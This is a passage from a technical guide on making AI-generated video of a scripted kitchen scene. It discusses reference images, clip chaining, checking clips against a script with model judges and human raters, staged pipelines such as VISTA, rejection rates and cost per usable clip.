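Chaining is fairly safe for the kitchen scene because the only join comes when the room is empty. It would be riskier in a longer version where the woman comes back to put out the fire. The last frame of the second clip doesn't show her, so the prompt would be the third clip's only source for her appearance.

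### What reference images add

A reference image fills that gap because it isn't tied to one frame. Models commonly turn it into extra tokens that every part of the clip can use through attention, so the woman's portrait is as available at 10 seconds as at the start. It can also show what the first frame hides, such as her face from the front or the back of her jumper.

But reference images give the user less control over layout than a first frame does. A portrait doesn't show where the woman stands, and separate pictures of a hob, a shelf and a towel don't show that the towel is above the burner. A first frame is therefore better for opening the kitchen scene, while references are more useful for anyone or anything that has to reappear later.

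A service that can extend an existing video may let the user supply more than its last frame. In one of ByteDance Seed's examples for Seedance 2.5, the prompt refers to the whole earlier video and asks the model to keep the same characters, scene, style and sound for another 30 seconds. In principle, the model can then use earlier frames to reproduce a face that isn't in the last one. ByteDance Seed says that characters and surroundings stay consistent through repeated extension, but gives no measurements.

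### Several shots in one pass

A model that generates several shots in one call places them one after another in the same latent and denoises them together. Attention can then match a face in the third shot with the same face in the first before either shot is finished. Long-context tuning, which Yuwei Guo and colleagues presented in 2025, adapts a single-shot model to work this way by extending its attention to all the shots in a scene. Systems that generate shots one at a time can instead store earlier keyframes and supply them with each new call.

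A system by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Manga2Animate*, can work either in one pass or clip by clip. It turns six panels of a Japanese comic into a short animation. AI agents write a script from the panels and draw a storyboard with one picture for each shot, and other agents compare both with the original comic and request corrections. The system then has two ways to make the video:

- In first-frame mode, each storyboard picture becomes the first frame of its own clip. The system generates two versions of each clip, and a reviewing model picks the better one, taking the previously chosen clip into account. The software then joins the clips.
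- In reference mode, the video model receives the complete script and the whole storyboard as a single reference image. It generates all the shots in one 15-second video. The system does this twice and keeps the better result.

The two modes performed nearly equally well with Seedance 2.0. Reference mode produced characters that looked more like the originals and backgrounds that were steadier, and it scored clearly higher for visual appeal (5.09 compared with 4.04 on one scale). First-frame mode matched the original backgrounds slightly better (0.778 compared with 0.768), and its characters were marginally steadier and its motion marginally smoother.

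This is weak evidence for choosing between them. The test covered only eight stories, all of them drawn, and Zhang and colleagues scored each segment separately. A character whose coat changed from red to blue between shots could therefore still score well for consistency within each shot.

Another comparison in the same paper slightly favours one pass. ViMax, a system that makes six separate clips for each story, used the same script, image model and video model as Manga2Animate. It scored 0.927 for steady characters and 0.948 for steady backgrounds, compared with 0.931 and 0.958 for Manga2Animate in reference mode. The differences are small, but ViMax's clips contained only about a quarter as much movement, which makes steadiness easier.

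The storyboard itself had a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a sheet of the original comic panels and kept the script, the character consistency score fell from 0.931 to 0.896. When they gave Seedance 2.0 the raw comic pages without the script or storyboard, it fell to 0.852. Some of those videos had the wrong story or showed panels, and even entire pages, as frames of the film. A reference image should therefore show its subject as plainly as possible, and the prompt should state what the image is for.

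### What Seedance 2.5's larger set of references changes

ByteDance Seed says the higher reference limit in Seedance 2.5 helps with ideas that involve several subjects, scenes and shot changes. The company also reports better handling of motion references and of clay renders, which are plain 3D models without colours or textures.

In one of its examples, a 20-second scene from a Peking opera, the prompt assigns one image to each of three performers and a fourth to the stage, then refers to each performer's image when that performer enters. With 30 image slots, a user could supply several views of each person and object and still have some left for the setting.

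ByteDance Seed gives no figures for how well the footage matches its references, or for whether 30 images work better than five. There seem to be no independent measurements either. The PVBench tests gave Seedance 2.5 at most a first frame, so they don't cover this. A higher limit on reference images doesn't guarantee better consistency. If one photograph shows the towel in warm light and another in cool light, the references contain two different blues, and the footage could match either.

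Users can test this by generating many videos from the same script with one reference per object, and again with several. The comparison should cover the end of the clip as well as the beginning, because the extra views ought to help at the end.

### What to look for in the kitchen scene

A second kettle is most likely to appear between 0 and 4 seconds, when the kettle passes from the woman's hand to the burner. The model may place a kettle on the hob before she has let go of the first one. A viewer should count the kettles just before she puts hers down, just after, and again as she leaves, because she could walk out still holding one. A second towel can appear in the same way. After 9 seconds, there should be one towel on the burner and none on the shelf.

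To check the towel's colour, the viewer can compare the same patch before and after the fall, using the end that lay on the shelf. The corner in the flame is unsuitable because it is supposed to darken. Some tint from the flame is acceptable on the parts nearest the burner. A new stripe, a different weave or a change from blue to white is a hallucination. If the colour changes slowly while the towel is still on the shelf, the cause is probably drift, and the tiles and worktop are likely to have shifted too.

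The room needs a separate check because mistakes in it are easier to miss. The hob should still have one burner and one knob, the shelf should be the same length, and no jug, window or lettering should have appeared. If the user has made the scene from two clips, the most useful comparison is between the first frame of the first clip and the last frame of the second, because the frames on either side of the join will match even if both have drifted.

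Nobody should be in the kitchen after 7 seconds, so the clip fails if the woman returns, whatever she is wearing. Different clothes or hair suggest that the model has invented a new person. If a longer script brings her back, her clothes become the main thing to check. The user should then supply a full-length reference image of her and mention the green jumper and short dark hair again in the prompt for that clip.

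## Checking a clip against its script

Two viewers may disagree about whether to accept a kitchen clip in which the towel falls a second late. The user has to settle the questions and the rule for passing before anyone watches the clip, so that both viewers reach the same verdict.

### From script to verdict

A check can follow five steps:

1. **Break the script into questions that each have one answer.** "Does the woman light the burner and leave?" has no right answer if she only leaves. "Is there a flame under the kettle?" and "Is the woman in the picture?" do. The questions should cover every end state, the order of events, and the things that must not appear.
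2. **Sample frames at even intervals,** and keep the time of each one.
3. **Have a vision-language model judge or a person answer the questions,** and allow "unclear" as an answer.
4. **Combine the answers under a stated rule,** for example that the clip passes only if every beat passes.
5. **Record what the footage shows wherever it differs from the script.** "Smoke rises behind the kettle before the towel lands" is more useful for revising a prompt than "beat 4 failed".

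A judge model that is given the script may report what the script calls for instead of what the clip shows. To prevent this, Khare and colleagues sent their judge one frame at a time, with definitions of what to look for but without neighbouring frames or the requested times. They instructed it to report what was visible, "not what ought to happen". It answered "unclear" to at least one question in under 1 percent of frames, and treating those answers as failures didn't change any clip's result. But they don't report comparing its labels with people's. Single frames also don't show motion. A hand resting on the control knob looks much like a hand turning it, so questions about actions need several frames in a row.

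### The kitchen clip in 21 frames

Khare and colleagues used 21 evenly spaced frames in their tests. In the 12-second kitchen scene, that many frames would be 0.6 seconds apart. If the towel is off the burner in one frame and on it in the next, the frames show only that it landed sometime in those 0.6 seconds. The towel's free fall from the shelf takes less than 0.6 seconds, so it could pass through the kettle without any sampled frame showing it.

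The labels below are invented to show how the calculation works. A beat passes if the change it requires falls entirely within its time window and the new state lasts at least two frames. It fails if the change falls entirely outside the window, and is undecided if the change could be inside or outside it.

| Beat | Label | True in frames from | Change happens between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
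| 0–4 s | Flame under the kettle | 3.6 to 12 s | 3.0 and 3.6 s | Pass |
| 4–7 s | Woman in the picture | 0 to 6.6 s | 6.6 and 7.2 s | Undecided |
| 7–9 s | Towel on the burner | 8.4 to 12 s | 7.8 and 8.4 s | Pass |
| 9–12 s | Smoke | 7.8 to 12 s | 7.2 and 7.8 s | Fail |

The second beat requires the woman to be gone by 7 seconds, but it is undecided because no sampled frame falls between 6.6 and 7.2 seconds. Looking at every frame in that gap would show when she was last visible, to within a twenty-fourth of a second. If that was at 6.9 seconds, for example, the beat passes.

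The clip still fails because the smoke starts at least 1.2 seconds too early. The order is also wrong, since the frame at 7.8 seconds shows smoke but no towel on the burner. If both had first appeared in the frame at 8.4 seconds, the labels would have fitted either order, and someone would have had to look at the frames in between.

Three of the four beats pass, so an average would give the clip 75 percent even though the smoke has no cause. An average is reasonable for comparing two versions of a script over many clips, but a clip should be kept only if every beat passes.

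### Similarity scores

The automatic method that needs the least computing compares the whole prompt with the whole clip. An encoder such as CLIP turns the text and each frame into lists of numbers, which are then compared to see how closely they match. This can reveal that a clip shows a garden instead of a kitchen, but it is poor at checking details, and a score averaged over frames doesn't depend on their order.

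*Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) measured this weakness with the VidHalLoc benchmark. Each item pairs a true statement about a real video with a false one that differs in one detail. In 100 items, that detail was the order of two events. Two similarity methods, EMScore and PAC-S, scored the true statement higher in 41 and 45 of these items respectively, which is no better than guessing.

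### Questions about extracted facts

*FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025) automates the first, third and fourth steps of the procedure. A language model extracts facts from the prompt about objects, their properties, their relations and the scene. It also writes longer facts that combine these, because a clip can satisfy each short fact and still get the combination wrong. If the prompt asks for one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, a clip in which one person wears both would satisfy "someone wears red" and "someone wears a blue hat".

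The language model then turns each fact into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. A vision-language model answers the questions from the clip. A "yes" counts only if the questions that question depends on also got a "yes", and the final score is the average.

Suppose the questions for the kitchen are:

1. Is there a towel?
2. Is the towel blue?
3. Does the towel fall onto the burner?
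4. Is there smoke?
5. Does the smoke come from the towel?

Questions 2 and 3 depend on question 1, and question 5 depends on questions 1 and 4. Suppose the clip has smoke but no towel, and the judge wrongly answers "yes" to question 2, which asks whether the towel is blue. A plain average gives 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The dependency rule counts that answer as zero because there is no towel, which lowers the score to 0.2.

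Jing and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of how faithfully 60 clips followed their prompts. The rank correlation was 0.78 for FIFA and 0.05 for CLIP-Score, a similarity method. About 99 percent of the questions matched facts that people had written down independently, but the answers were less reliable. The best of six vision-language models agreed with the majority of three people on 80 percent of 555 questions.

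If a judge answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect clip has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten questions in a check (0.8¹⁰). A rule that requires a clip to pass every question therefore needs either a much better judge or a person to review the failures.

FIFA's questions also cover only what the prompt contains, so a second kettle in the clip doesn't lower the score. The "Must not appear" field covers some of these additions. An open request, such as "List every object on the worktop and the hob", can reveal others the writer didn't think to forbid.

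### Model checking

Order and timing need a method that keeps track of when each label is true. One option is to give every frame a yes-or-no label and test the labels against a temporal formula, as Khare and colleagues did. Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, use probabilities instead. Their method, NeuS-V, works as follows:

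1. A language model converts the prompt into temporal formulas.
2. A vision-language model looks at three frames at a time and gives its confidence that each label is true.
3. The software represents the clip as a chain of states. Each state is one combination of true and false labels, and its probability is the product of the confidences. If the confidence is 0.9 for "towel on the burner" and 0.2 for "smoke", the state with a towel and no smoke has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.
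4. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of states that satisfy the formula.

Take the requirement that there is no smoke until the towel lands, and suppose that three successive groups of frames produce these invented confidences:

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel on the burner | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Smoke | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

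The first group must be free of smoke (0.9). Then either the towel is on the burner in the second group (0.1), or the second group has neither towel nor smoke (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) and the towel is on the burner in the third (0.9). The total is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.18 × 0.9), or about 0.24. The score is low because the smoke probably came too early, and it doesn't depend on one uncertain label.

NeuS-V calculates four such probabilities, for objects, positions, actions and the prompt as a whole. It rescales each by comparison with other clips and averages them. Sharan and colleagues asked people to rate how well clips matched their prompts and to disregard visual quality. For the four video models tested, the correlation between these ratings and the NeuS-V scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. When the judge received one frame at a time instead of three, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.51.

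These correlations are moderate, good enough to compare models over many prompts but not to accept or reject a single clip. A stronger judge would probably raise them, since these tests used a small model from 2024. Like FIFA, the method also doesn't penalize content that nobody requested, so a cat on the worktop affects the result only if a formula mentions cats. A stronger judge wouldn't fix this.

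### How far to trust the judges

VidHalLoc gives the most direct measurement of how often automatic checkers are right. To get an item right, a checker had to accept the true statement and reject the false one. Chen, Mahmood and Dras tested 15 methods on 800 items, including these:

| Method | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
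| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| Owl-Con (trained to compare text with video) | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| PAC-S (similarity) | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% |
| EMScore (similarity) | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |

The similarity methods judged both statements correctly less than 25 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing coins. Their scores for the two statements are usually so close that both fall on the same side of the pass mark.

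General-purpose models did far better than the specialised detectors, but this doesn't show that breaking a script into questions is a mistake. FIFA, which uses that method, relied on an older vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and its errors in extracting facts and answering questions add up. A fair test would run FIFA's questions through Gemini 3 Flash.

The 15 methods averaged 54.5 percent accuracy on objects, counts, properties and positions, and 35 percent on actions, event order and camera changes. Even Gemini 3 Flash was 27 percentage points less accurate on the second group. FIFA got 21 percent of the event-order items right and gave both orders the same score on 51 percent.

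*TOC-Bench*, by Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), concentrates on following objects through time. It has 2,323 questions about real videos that last 29 seconds on average. Most of the 23 models received 32 frames, or roughly one per second. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score:

| Type of question | People | GPT-5.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an event happens | 94.5% | 68.9% | 50% |
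| Order of events for two objects | 87.2% | 63.1% | 50% |
| Putting events in sequence | 80.0% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Counting events | 84.0% | 18.3% | 25% |
| Whether a returning object is the same one | 100% | 91.3% | 50% |
| Questions that mention something that isn't there | 89.5% | 42.8% | 25% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |

These scores are lower than a judge would get on an ordinary checklist, because Chen, Meng and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, from a single frame or from shuffled frames. The remaining questions resemble the hardest part of checking a script.

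The identity result is weak evidence, though it looks reassuring. The scores are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests the test had only 23 questions. Several models that did badly elsewhere scored 100 percent, and one scored zero, as would happen if nearly all the questions had the same answer. The result is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a judge would notice that a different woman had returned to the kitchen.

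The last type of question matters when wording checks. "When does the towel start to smoke?" assumes that it smokes, so a judge may give a time for something that never happened. It is safer to ask first whether the towel smokes, and then when, if the answer is yes.

Sound adds another difficulty. *Omni-Judge* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that processes video, audio and text together, using clips that Sora 2 and Veo 3 made from 300 prompts. Overall, its scores agreed with people's about as well as older automatic measures did. It was strongest on meaning, such as whether the picture or sound matched the prompt. It was weaker on picture quality and on synchronization between sound and picture, because it processes too few frames per second. For the kitchen clip, such a judge could probably confirm that the igniter clicks, but not that it clicks as the knob turns.

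VidHalLoc and TOC-Bench both use real footage, which lacks the faults of generated video, such as a towel merging with a kettle. Their figures may therefore overstate how well a judge handles generated clips. They may also understate how well newer judges perform, since judges improve quickly and several of the tested models have newer versions. A trial on the user's own clips is the best guide, but a small trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a judge agrees with people on 45 of 50 clips, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent.

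### Checking by people

People also make mistakes. In TOC-Bench, they put events in the wrong order in 20 percent of the sequencing questions. Using several raters can reduce errors. If each rater is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 97 percent of the time. An odd number of raters avoids ties on yes-or-no questions. Jing and colleagues used three, and Liang and colleagues used six.

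Raters should work independently, without knowing which model or script produced a clip. Two workers reviewed VidHalLoc's items after practising on 30 samples. Each saw the items in a different random order, without the original labels or the other's answers.

The share of answers on which raters agree can be misleading. If two raters each pass 80 percent of clips at random, they will still agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

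κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 90 percent of such clips have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. VidHalLoc's two workers agreed on the type of error in 96.6 percent of items. With eight equally common types, chance agreement was about 12.5 percent, so kappa was 0.96. For three or more raters, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. Jing and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 for judgments of whether FIFA's questions matched the prompt.

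Low agreement between raters often means that the question is vague. Raters will disagree more about "Does the towel fall naturally?" than about "Is the towel in contact with the burner at 9 seconds?". They can also agree and be wrong, since they can all miss the same half-second event. Letting them pause and step through the clip frame by frame reduces that risk.

When viewers vote between pairs of clips, they may favor the better-looking clip over the one that follows the script more closely. The votes also don't give a pass rate, because one clip wins even if both leave out a scripted event, such as the falling towel.

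The human ratings collected by Liang and colleagues show how looks and adherence can diverge. Their raters scored nine qualities separately, from 1 to 5:

| | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 4.32 | 4.49 |
| Visual appeal | 3.81 | 4.22 |
| Match between picture and prompt | 4.73 | 4.45 |

Veo 3's clips looked better, but Sora 2's followed the prompt more closely, so a single vote on the "better" clip would have mixed visual quality with prompt-following. The high scores for matching the prompt are also weak evidence of how well a model would follow a script as long as the kitchen's, because over 70 percent of the prompts had fewer than 20 words.

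### What to automate

Ordinary software can check the clip's length, find cuts and measure whether the fixed points of the kitchen stay in place. A vision-language model can judge things that stay visible for a second or more, such as the unlit burner in the first frame, the colour of the towel, the flame after the woman leaves and the empty kitchen at the end. It can also timestamp those changes to within one frame interval. Because model judges are poor at sequencing events, a program should then work out the order from the timestamped labels.

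People should check whatever depends on motion, brief moments or causes. In the kitchen clip, that means the kettle leaving the woman's hand, the towel's path from shelf to burner, the source of the smoke and the timing of the igniter's click. They should also decide the cases that the judge marked "unclear" and those in which two events fall within the same frame interval. It is best for both the judge, given an open question, and a person to look for unexpected objects.

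When the event is rare, a person should still check the clips that a judge passes. Suppose the towel falls correctly in 30 percent of clips, and the judge has the same error rates as Gemini 3 Flash in VidHalLoc. Out of 1,000 clips, it would accept about 295 of the 300 good ones and 108 of the 700 bad ones. More than a quarter of the accepted clips would be wrong, but the person would have only about 400 to watch instead of 1,000. They should also watch a random sample of the rejected clips, because if the judge rejects good clips, the user has to generate more for each one they keep.

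## What the staged pipeline gains over a single prompt, and what a usable clip costs

A staged pipeline takes more work than a single prompt because someone has to write the script, check the first-frame image and compare every clip with the plan. The extra work is worthwhile if it produces better footage or fewer unusable clips, but few studies have compared the two approaches directly.

### VISTA's six stages

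The closest test of the whole process comes from VISTA, a platform Liu and colleagues built to generate first-person scenes in which an AI assistant should help, sometimes before anyone asks. The user enters a seed, a short description of the situation, and VISTA turns it into a clip in six stages. The last column shows how the kitchen scene would fit these stages, apart from its fixed camera.

| Stage | What it settles | In the kitchen scene |
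|---|---|---|
| 1. Design brief | The kind of situation, the speech and the evidence that must be visible | A hazard that nobody mentions, with visible smoke |
| 2. Scene affordance | The setting, the objects and their positions | A towel hanging over a shelf above the burner |
| 3. Event skeleton | 12 seconds of beats, each with a duration, action, camera behaviour and end state | The four beats |
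| 4. Mode binding | How far the person notices the problem, shown through gaze, hands and speech | The woman leaves without looking at the towel |
| 5. Render package | The instructions for the video model, including required and forbidden content | The finished prompt |
| 6. Media evidence | The first frame, an optional motion sheet to guide movement, the clips, and a record of how each was made | The approved still and the clips made from it |

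The user can edit the plan at any stage, or describe a change in ordinary language and then accept or reject the edit VISTA proposes. With each proposed edit, VISTA lists the later stages that would need redoing. It generates no images or video until the user authorises it, so the user can correct a misunderstanding in the script without wasting a clip. The fifth stage limits how much each shot contains and flags small labels as likely to fail.

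### The blinded test

Liu and colleagues compared VISTA with two simpler methods on 60 cases. In 45, someone needed help. The other 15 showed ordinary scenes without a problem, to test whether the method would add one. Each case had three silent 12-second clips, all made with the same video model, which was Seedance 2.0 for 30 cases and Sora 2 for the other 30.

Eleven computer science students judged the clips without knowing how each was made. They read the seed, chose the clip that matched it best, and rated each clip's match from 1 to 5. Most cases had three judges and the rest had two, for 165 judgments in total.

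| Method | Input | Votes for best match | Average match with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | The full plan, with people reviewing and selecting the clip | 52.1% | 3.65 |
| One pass with a first frame | The seed, a still based on it and, for Seedance only, a motion sheet | 22.4% | 3.27 |
| One pass from the seed | The seed and a standard instruction to use a first-person view | 25.5% | 3.22 |

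VISTA's lead in the ratings is statistically significant against both alternatives (p = 0.021 and 0.014, corrected for two comparisons) but modest, at about 0.4 points. Even the clips that people had selected averaged only 3.65 out of 5.

Selection alone could produce a lead of this size. Suppose VISTA's script made no difference, but reviewers chose the better of two VISTA clips while each of the other methods had only one. One of VISTA's two clips would be the best of the four half the time, so VISTA would win about 50 percent of the votes. The ratings fit this explanation too. The better of two clips is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so if clip ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, selection would add about 0.4 points. This assumes that everyone recognises the better clip; if judges were less reliable, reviewers would need more clips to choose from to produce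 the same lead.

The test therefore shows that the whole workflow beats a single attempt, but not how much the script contributes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would give every method the same number of clips and have the same people pick the best clip from each method, without knowing which method made it. Half of the original test can no longer be repeated, because the Sora 2 API has shut down and, according to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, has no one-to-one replacement.

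The two simpler methods scored about the same, so adding a first frame had no clear benefit. The frame came directly from the seed, without a script to specify which objects had to be visible or where, and any mistake in it would have carried over into the clip. The seeds also describe situations that develop over several seconds, and a first frame shows only the beginning. In the PVBench tests, a first frame made clips follow the prompt more closely overall but didn't improve the actions.

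### Starting from dialogue instead of a seed

Mu, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Script is All You Need*, started with dialogue, which leaves out nearly everything the camera should show. They trained a language model, ScripterAgent, to turn the dialogue into a script with timed shots, positions, camera work and character descriptions. A second program divides the script into pieces short enough for the video model, avoids cutting in the middle of a shot, and uses the last frame generated from each piece to start the next.

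They tested seven video models on 50 scenes, with and without this system. To measure timing, they introduced a score called Visual-Script Alignment:

alignment = sum of similarity(frame, instruction scheduled for that moment) / number of frames

CLIP measures the similarity. If the script schedules the towel's fall for 7 to 9 seconds, CLIP compares every frame in those two seconds with the text about the fall, so the score drops if the towel falls at 3 seconds instead.

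Such an error can lower the average score only slightly, because all the frames show the same kitchen. Suppose a frame scores 52 when it shows the scheduled beat and 48 when it shows a different one. If the last two beats are wrong, 5 of the 12 seconds score 48, and the average drops from 52 to 50.3.

| Average for seven models | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-Script Alignment | 50.7 | 52.8 |
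| CLIP similarity, ignoring time | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| People's rating for faithfulness to the script, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| People's rating for visual appeal, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| People's rating for physical plausibility, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Mu and colleagues say in their introduction that the system improves alignment by over 7 points, but the gains in their results are 1.8 to 2.4 points. The similarity score that ignores time rose almost as much, so most of the improvement could come from better content rather than better timing.

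The gains in human ratings are larger but hard to attribute to the script. Ratings for appeal and plausibility rose at least as much as those for faithfulness, so people may have liked the new clips better overall. The system also joins clips in a way that should keep characters consistent, and its script adds facts missing from the dialogue. The comparison shows that a video model does better when given a description of how a scene looks, but it gives little evidence about whether a timed script works better than a good paragraph with the same facts.

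With the system, Sora 2 Pro had the highest rating for visual appeal (4.8), while HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the highest for faithfulness to the script (4.6).

### Where a first frame helps most

The benefit of a first frame is clearer when the frame already shows what is required. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with writing on signs, packages, screens and other objects. Each of its 300 prompts specifies two to six pieces of text, with a median total of about 100 words and symbols per video.

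They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be added, removed or replaced to correct the text, divided by the number of words requested. If a jar should read "green tea" but reads "green tae", the rate is 0.5. A separate list of 20 yes-or-no questions covers the rest of the scene, including its movement.

The experiment compared three ways of using the same video model, MiniMax H3:

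- **Direct generation:** The model received only the prompt.
- **Plain first frame:** It also received a still, the first one that the iterative method produced.
- **Iterative method:** An AI agent generated candidate stills, had a vision-language model check them, and edited or replaced them. It then wrote a plan for the movement, generated video, reviewed the result, and could revise the plan and try again before choosing a final clip.

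Direct generation had a word error rate of 0.447. The plain first frame reduced it to about 0.33, and the iterative method reduced it to 0.302. The first frame alone accounted for almost four-fifths of the improvement. The share of scene requirements met rose from 75.6 percent with direct generation to 83.2 percent with the iterative method.

Even the plain still depended partly on the agent, which had written its prompt. The scoring also favours first frames. Huang and colleagues removed the opening frame before scoring, but the checker read each piece of text where it was clearest, which could be a fraction of a second later. Text that deteriorated towards the end of the clip could therefore still score well.

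This helps explain why a still improved the writing here but made little difference in the VISTA test. An image model can draw a label correctly before the video begins, but the video model has to generate any action that follows. In the kitchen scene, for example, a good still can show the towel on the shelf above the burner, but the video model has to make it fall. In direct generation, MiniMax H3 met 87 percent of the requirements for the scene's appearance but only 54 percent of those for movement.

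As in the VISTA test, the iterative method could choose between several videos while the other two methods had one each, so its advantage over the plain first frame includes the benefit of selection. In scenes of user interfaces, it had a slightly higher word error rate than the plain first frame.

### How often people reject clips

The number of clips a user has to generate depends on how many fail. In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) report failure rates for the 11 open models they used to build a dataset for testing software that detects synthetic videos of people. A vision-language model described 1,363 real videos, people checked and corrected the descriptions, and each video model generated a clip from every description.

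Five people inspected the videos for malformed bodies, flicker, vanishing objects, missing actions and other faults. One objection was enough to reject a video.

| Model | Rejected | Average time to generate a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 1.6% | 14 min |
| LTX-2.3 | 2.0% | 3.5 min |
| MAGI-1 | 3.4% | 17 min |
| SkyReels-V2 | 3.9% | 24 min |
| Helios | 4.5% | 30 s |
| Self-Forcing | 9.0% | 10 s |
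| CogVideoX | 13.0% | 5 min |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 18.7% | 2.5 min |
| CausVid | 31.5% | – |
| OpenSora 2.0 | 40.4% | – |
| Step-Video-T2V | 57.1% | – |

Leotta and colleagues left the last three models out of the dataset because more than a quarter of their clips failed. They attribute most of those failures to the models rather than the prompts. For example, OpenSora 2.0 often produced motionless people, and Step-Video-T2V produced people with deformed bodies.

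For the other models, the computing time per accepted clip depends far more on speed than on the rejection rate. Self-Forcing needs about 11 seconds per accepted clip and Wan 2.1 needs over 14 minutes, even though Self-Forcing fails more than five times as often. However, a fast model that fails more often takes up more of the reviewers' time.

The low rejection rates don't apply to the kitchen scene. The clips behind those rates last 4 to 6 seconds, many of the source videos are close-ups of people, such as a newsreader at a desk, and the descriptions contain no schedule of events. Models fail much more often on harder requests. The five open models that Khare and colleagues tested met requirements on order and time in only 9 to 36 percent of clips, and none of about 300 clips from the untuned model in the DesignOrbit study completed an orbit.

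### From a pass rate to a number of attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get a usable clip. In the earlier example, four independent beats at 80 percent each give a pass rate of 41 percent, so the average is about 2.4 attempts.

A budget that covers only the average number of attempts can run out before producing a usable clip. The chance of at least one usable clip is 65 percent with two attempts, 88 percent with four and 96 percent with six. Generating four clips at once saves waiting and often gives the user a choice, since 1.6 of them pass on average, but generating one at a time and stopping at the first success costs less.

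In reality, the beats depend on each other. When one failure causes another, both fall in the same clip, which leaves more clips entirely right. With each beat at 80 percent, the pass rate for the whole scene could be as high as 80 percent, if all the failures coincide, or as low as 20 percent, if every failure spoils a different clip. A usable clip would then take between 1.25 and 5 attempts on average. A user can estimate the actual pass rate by generating a batch and counting the clips in which every beat is right.

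Repeated attempts may not be independent either, because they share a script and often a still. Suppose that one still in four has a fault that ruins every clip made from it, such as a towel too far back on the shelf to fall, and that clips from the other stills pass about 55 percent of the time. The overall pass rate remains 41 percent. But if the user makes six clips from one unchecked still, the chance of getting at least one usable clip is 74 percent, compared with 96 percent if the attempts were independent. More attempts from the same still would hardly improve it, since a quarter of the stills never produce a usable clip.

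### What the kitchen scene costs

Prices differ several-fold between models. Google lists Veo 3.1 at $0.40 per second at 720p, with a Fast version at $0.10 and a Lite version at $0.05. It lists Gemini Omni Flash at about $0.10 per second, and eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* gives the same figure for version 1.1. The 30 percent price cut announced for version 1.2 would bring that to about $0.07.

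According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Seedance 2.0 costs $0.30 per second through the reseller Higgsfield. Build Fast with AI lists Alibaba's price for Wan 3.0 at $0.10 per second for 720p, temporarily reduced to $0.07.

The next table uses the assumed success rate of 80 percent per beat. The Veo rows are for the two-clip version described earlier, made from an 8-second clip and a 6-second clip.

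| Model, at 720p | Footage for one attempt | Cost of one attempt | Average cost of a usable scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 12 s | $0.84 | $2.05 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 12 s | $3.60 | $8.79 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 14 s in two clips | $1.40 | $2.19 |
| Veo 3.1 | 14 s in two clips | $5.60 | $8.75 |

The Veo scenes need fewer repeats because each clip contains two beats and passes 64 percent of the time, and the user repeats only the clip that failed. Splitting the scene the same way would reduce Omni's average cost from $2.05 to $1.31, if joining the clips causes no new problems. The table doesn't show which model is the best value, because the models' real success rates probably differ. A model that costs four times as much per second is still cheaper per usable clip if it succeeds more than four times as often.

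Lower resolution also saves money. Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* lists prices from $0.03 per second at 360p to $0.30 at 4K, and recommends testing a shot at 360p before paying for the final resolution. But a new render at a higher resolution may be a different clip, so it can fail even if the draft was right. eesel AI suggests enlarging the good drafts instead, which keeps the action the user has already approved. However, it may be hard to judge at 360p whether the corner of a towel touches a flame.

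### What a check on the still saves

A still costs little compared with a clip. Google charges $0.067 for a picture of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels from its Gemini 3.1 Flash Image model. Checking the picture mainly takes a person's time.

The following calculation uses Omni 1.2 and assumes, as before, that one still in four is faulty. It also assumes that a reviewer earns $20 an hour, checks a still in 30 seconds and a clip in two minutes, and catches every fault. If stills are not checked, the user makes a new still for every attempt; if they are, the user makes stills until one is sound, then generates every clip from it.

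| Average cost per usable clip | Still not checked | Still checked |
|---|---|---|
| Making stills | $0.16 | $0.09 |
| Checking stills | – | $0.22 |
| Generating clips | $2.05 | $1.54 |
| Checking clips | $1.63 | $1.22 |
| Total | $3.84 | $3.07 |

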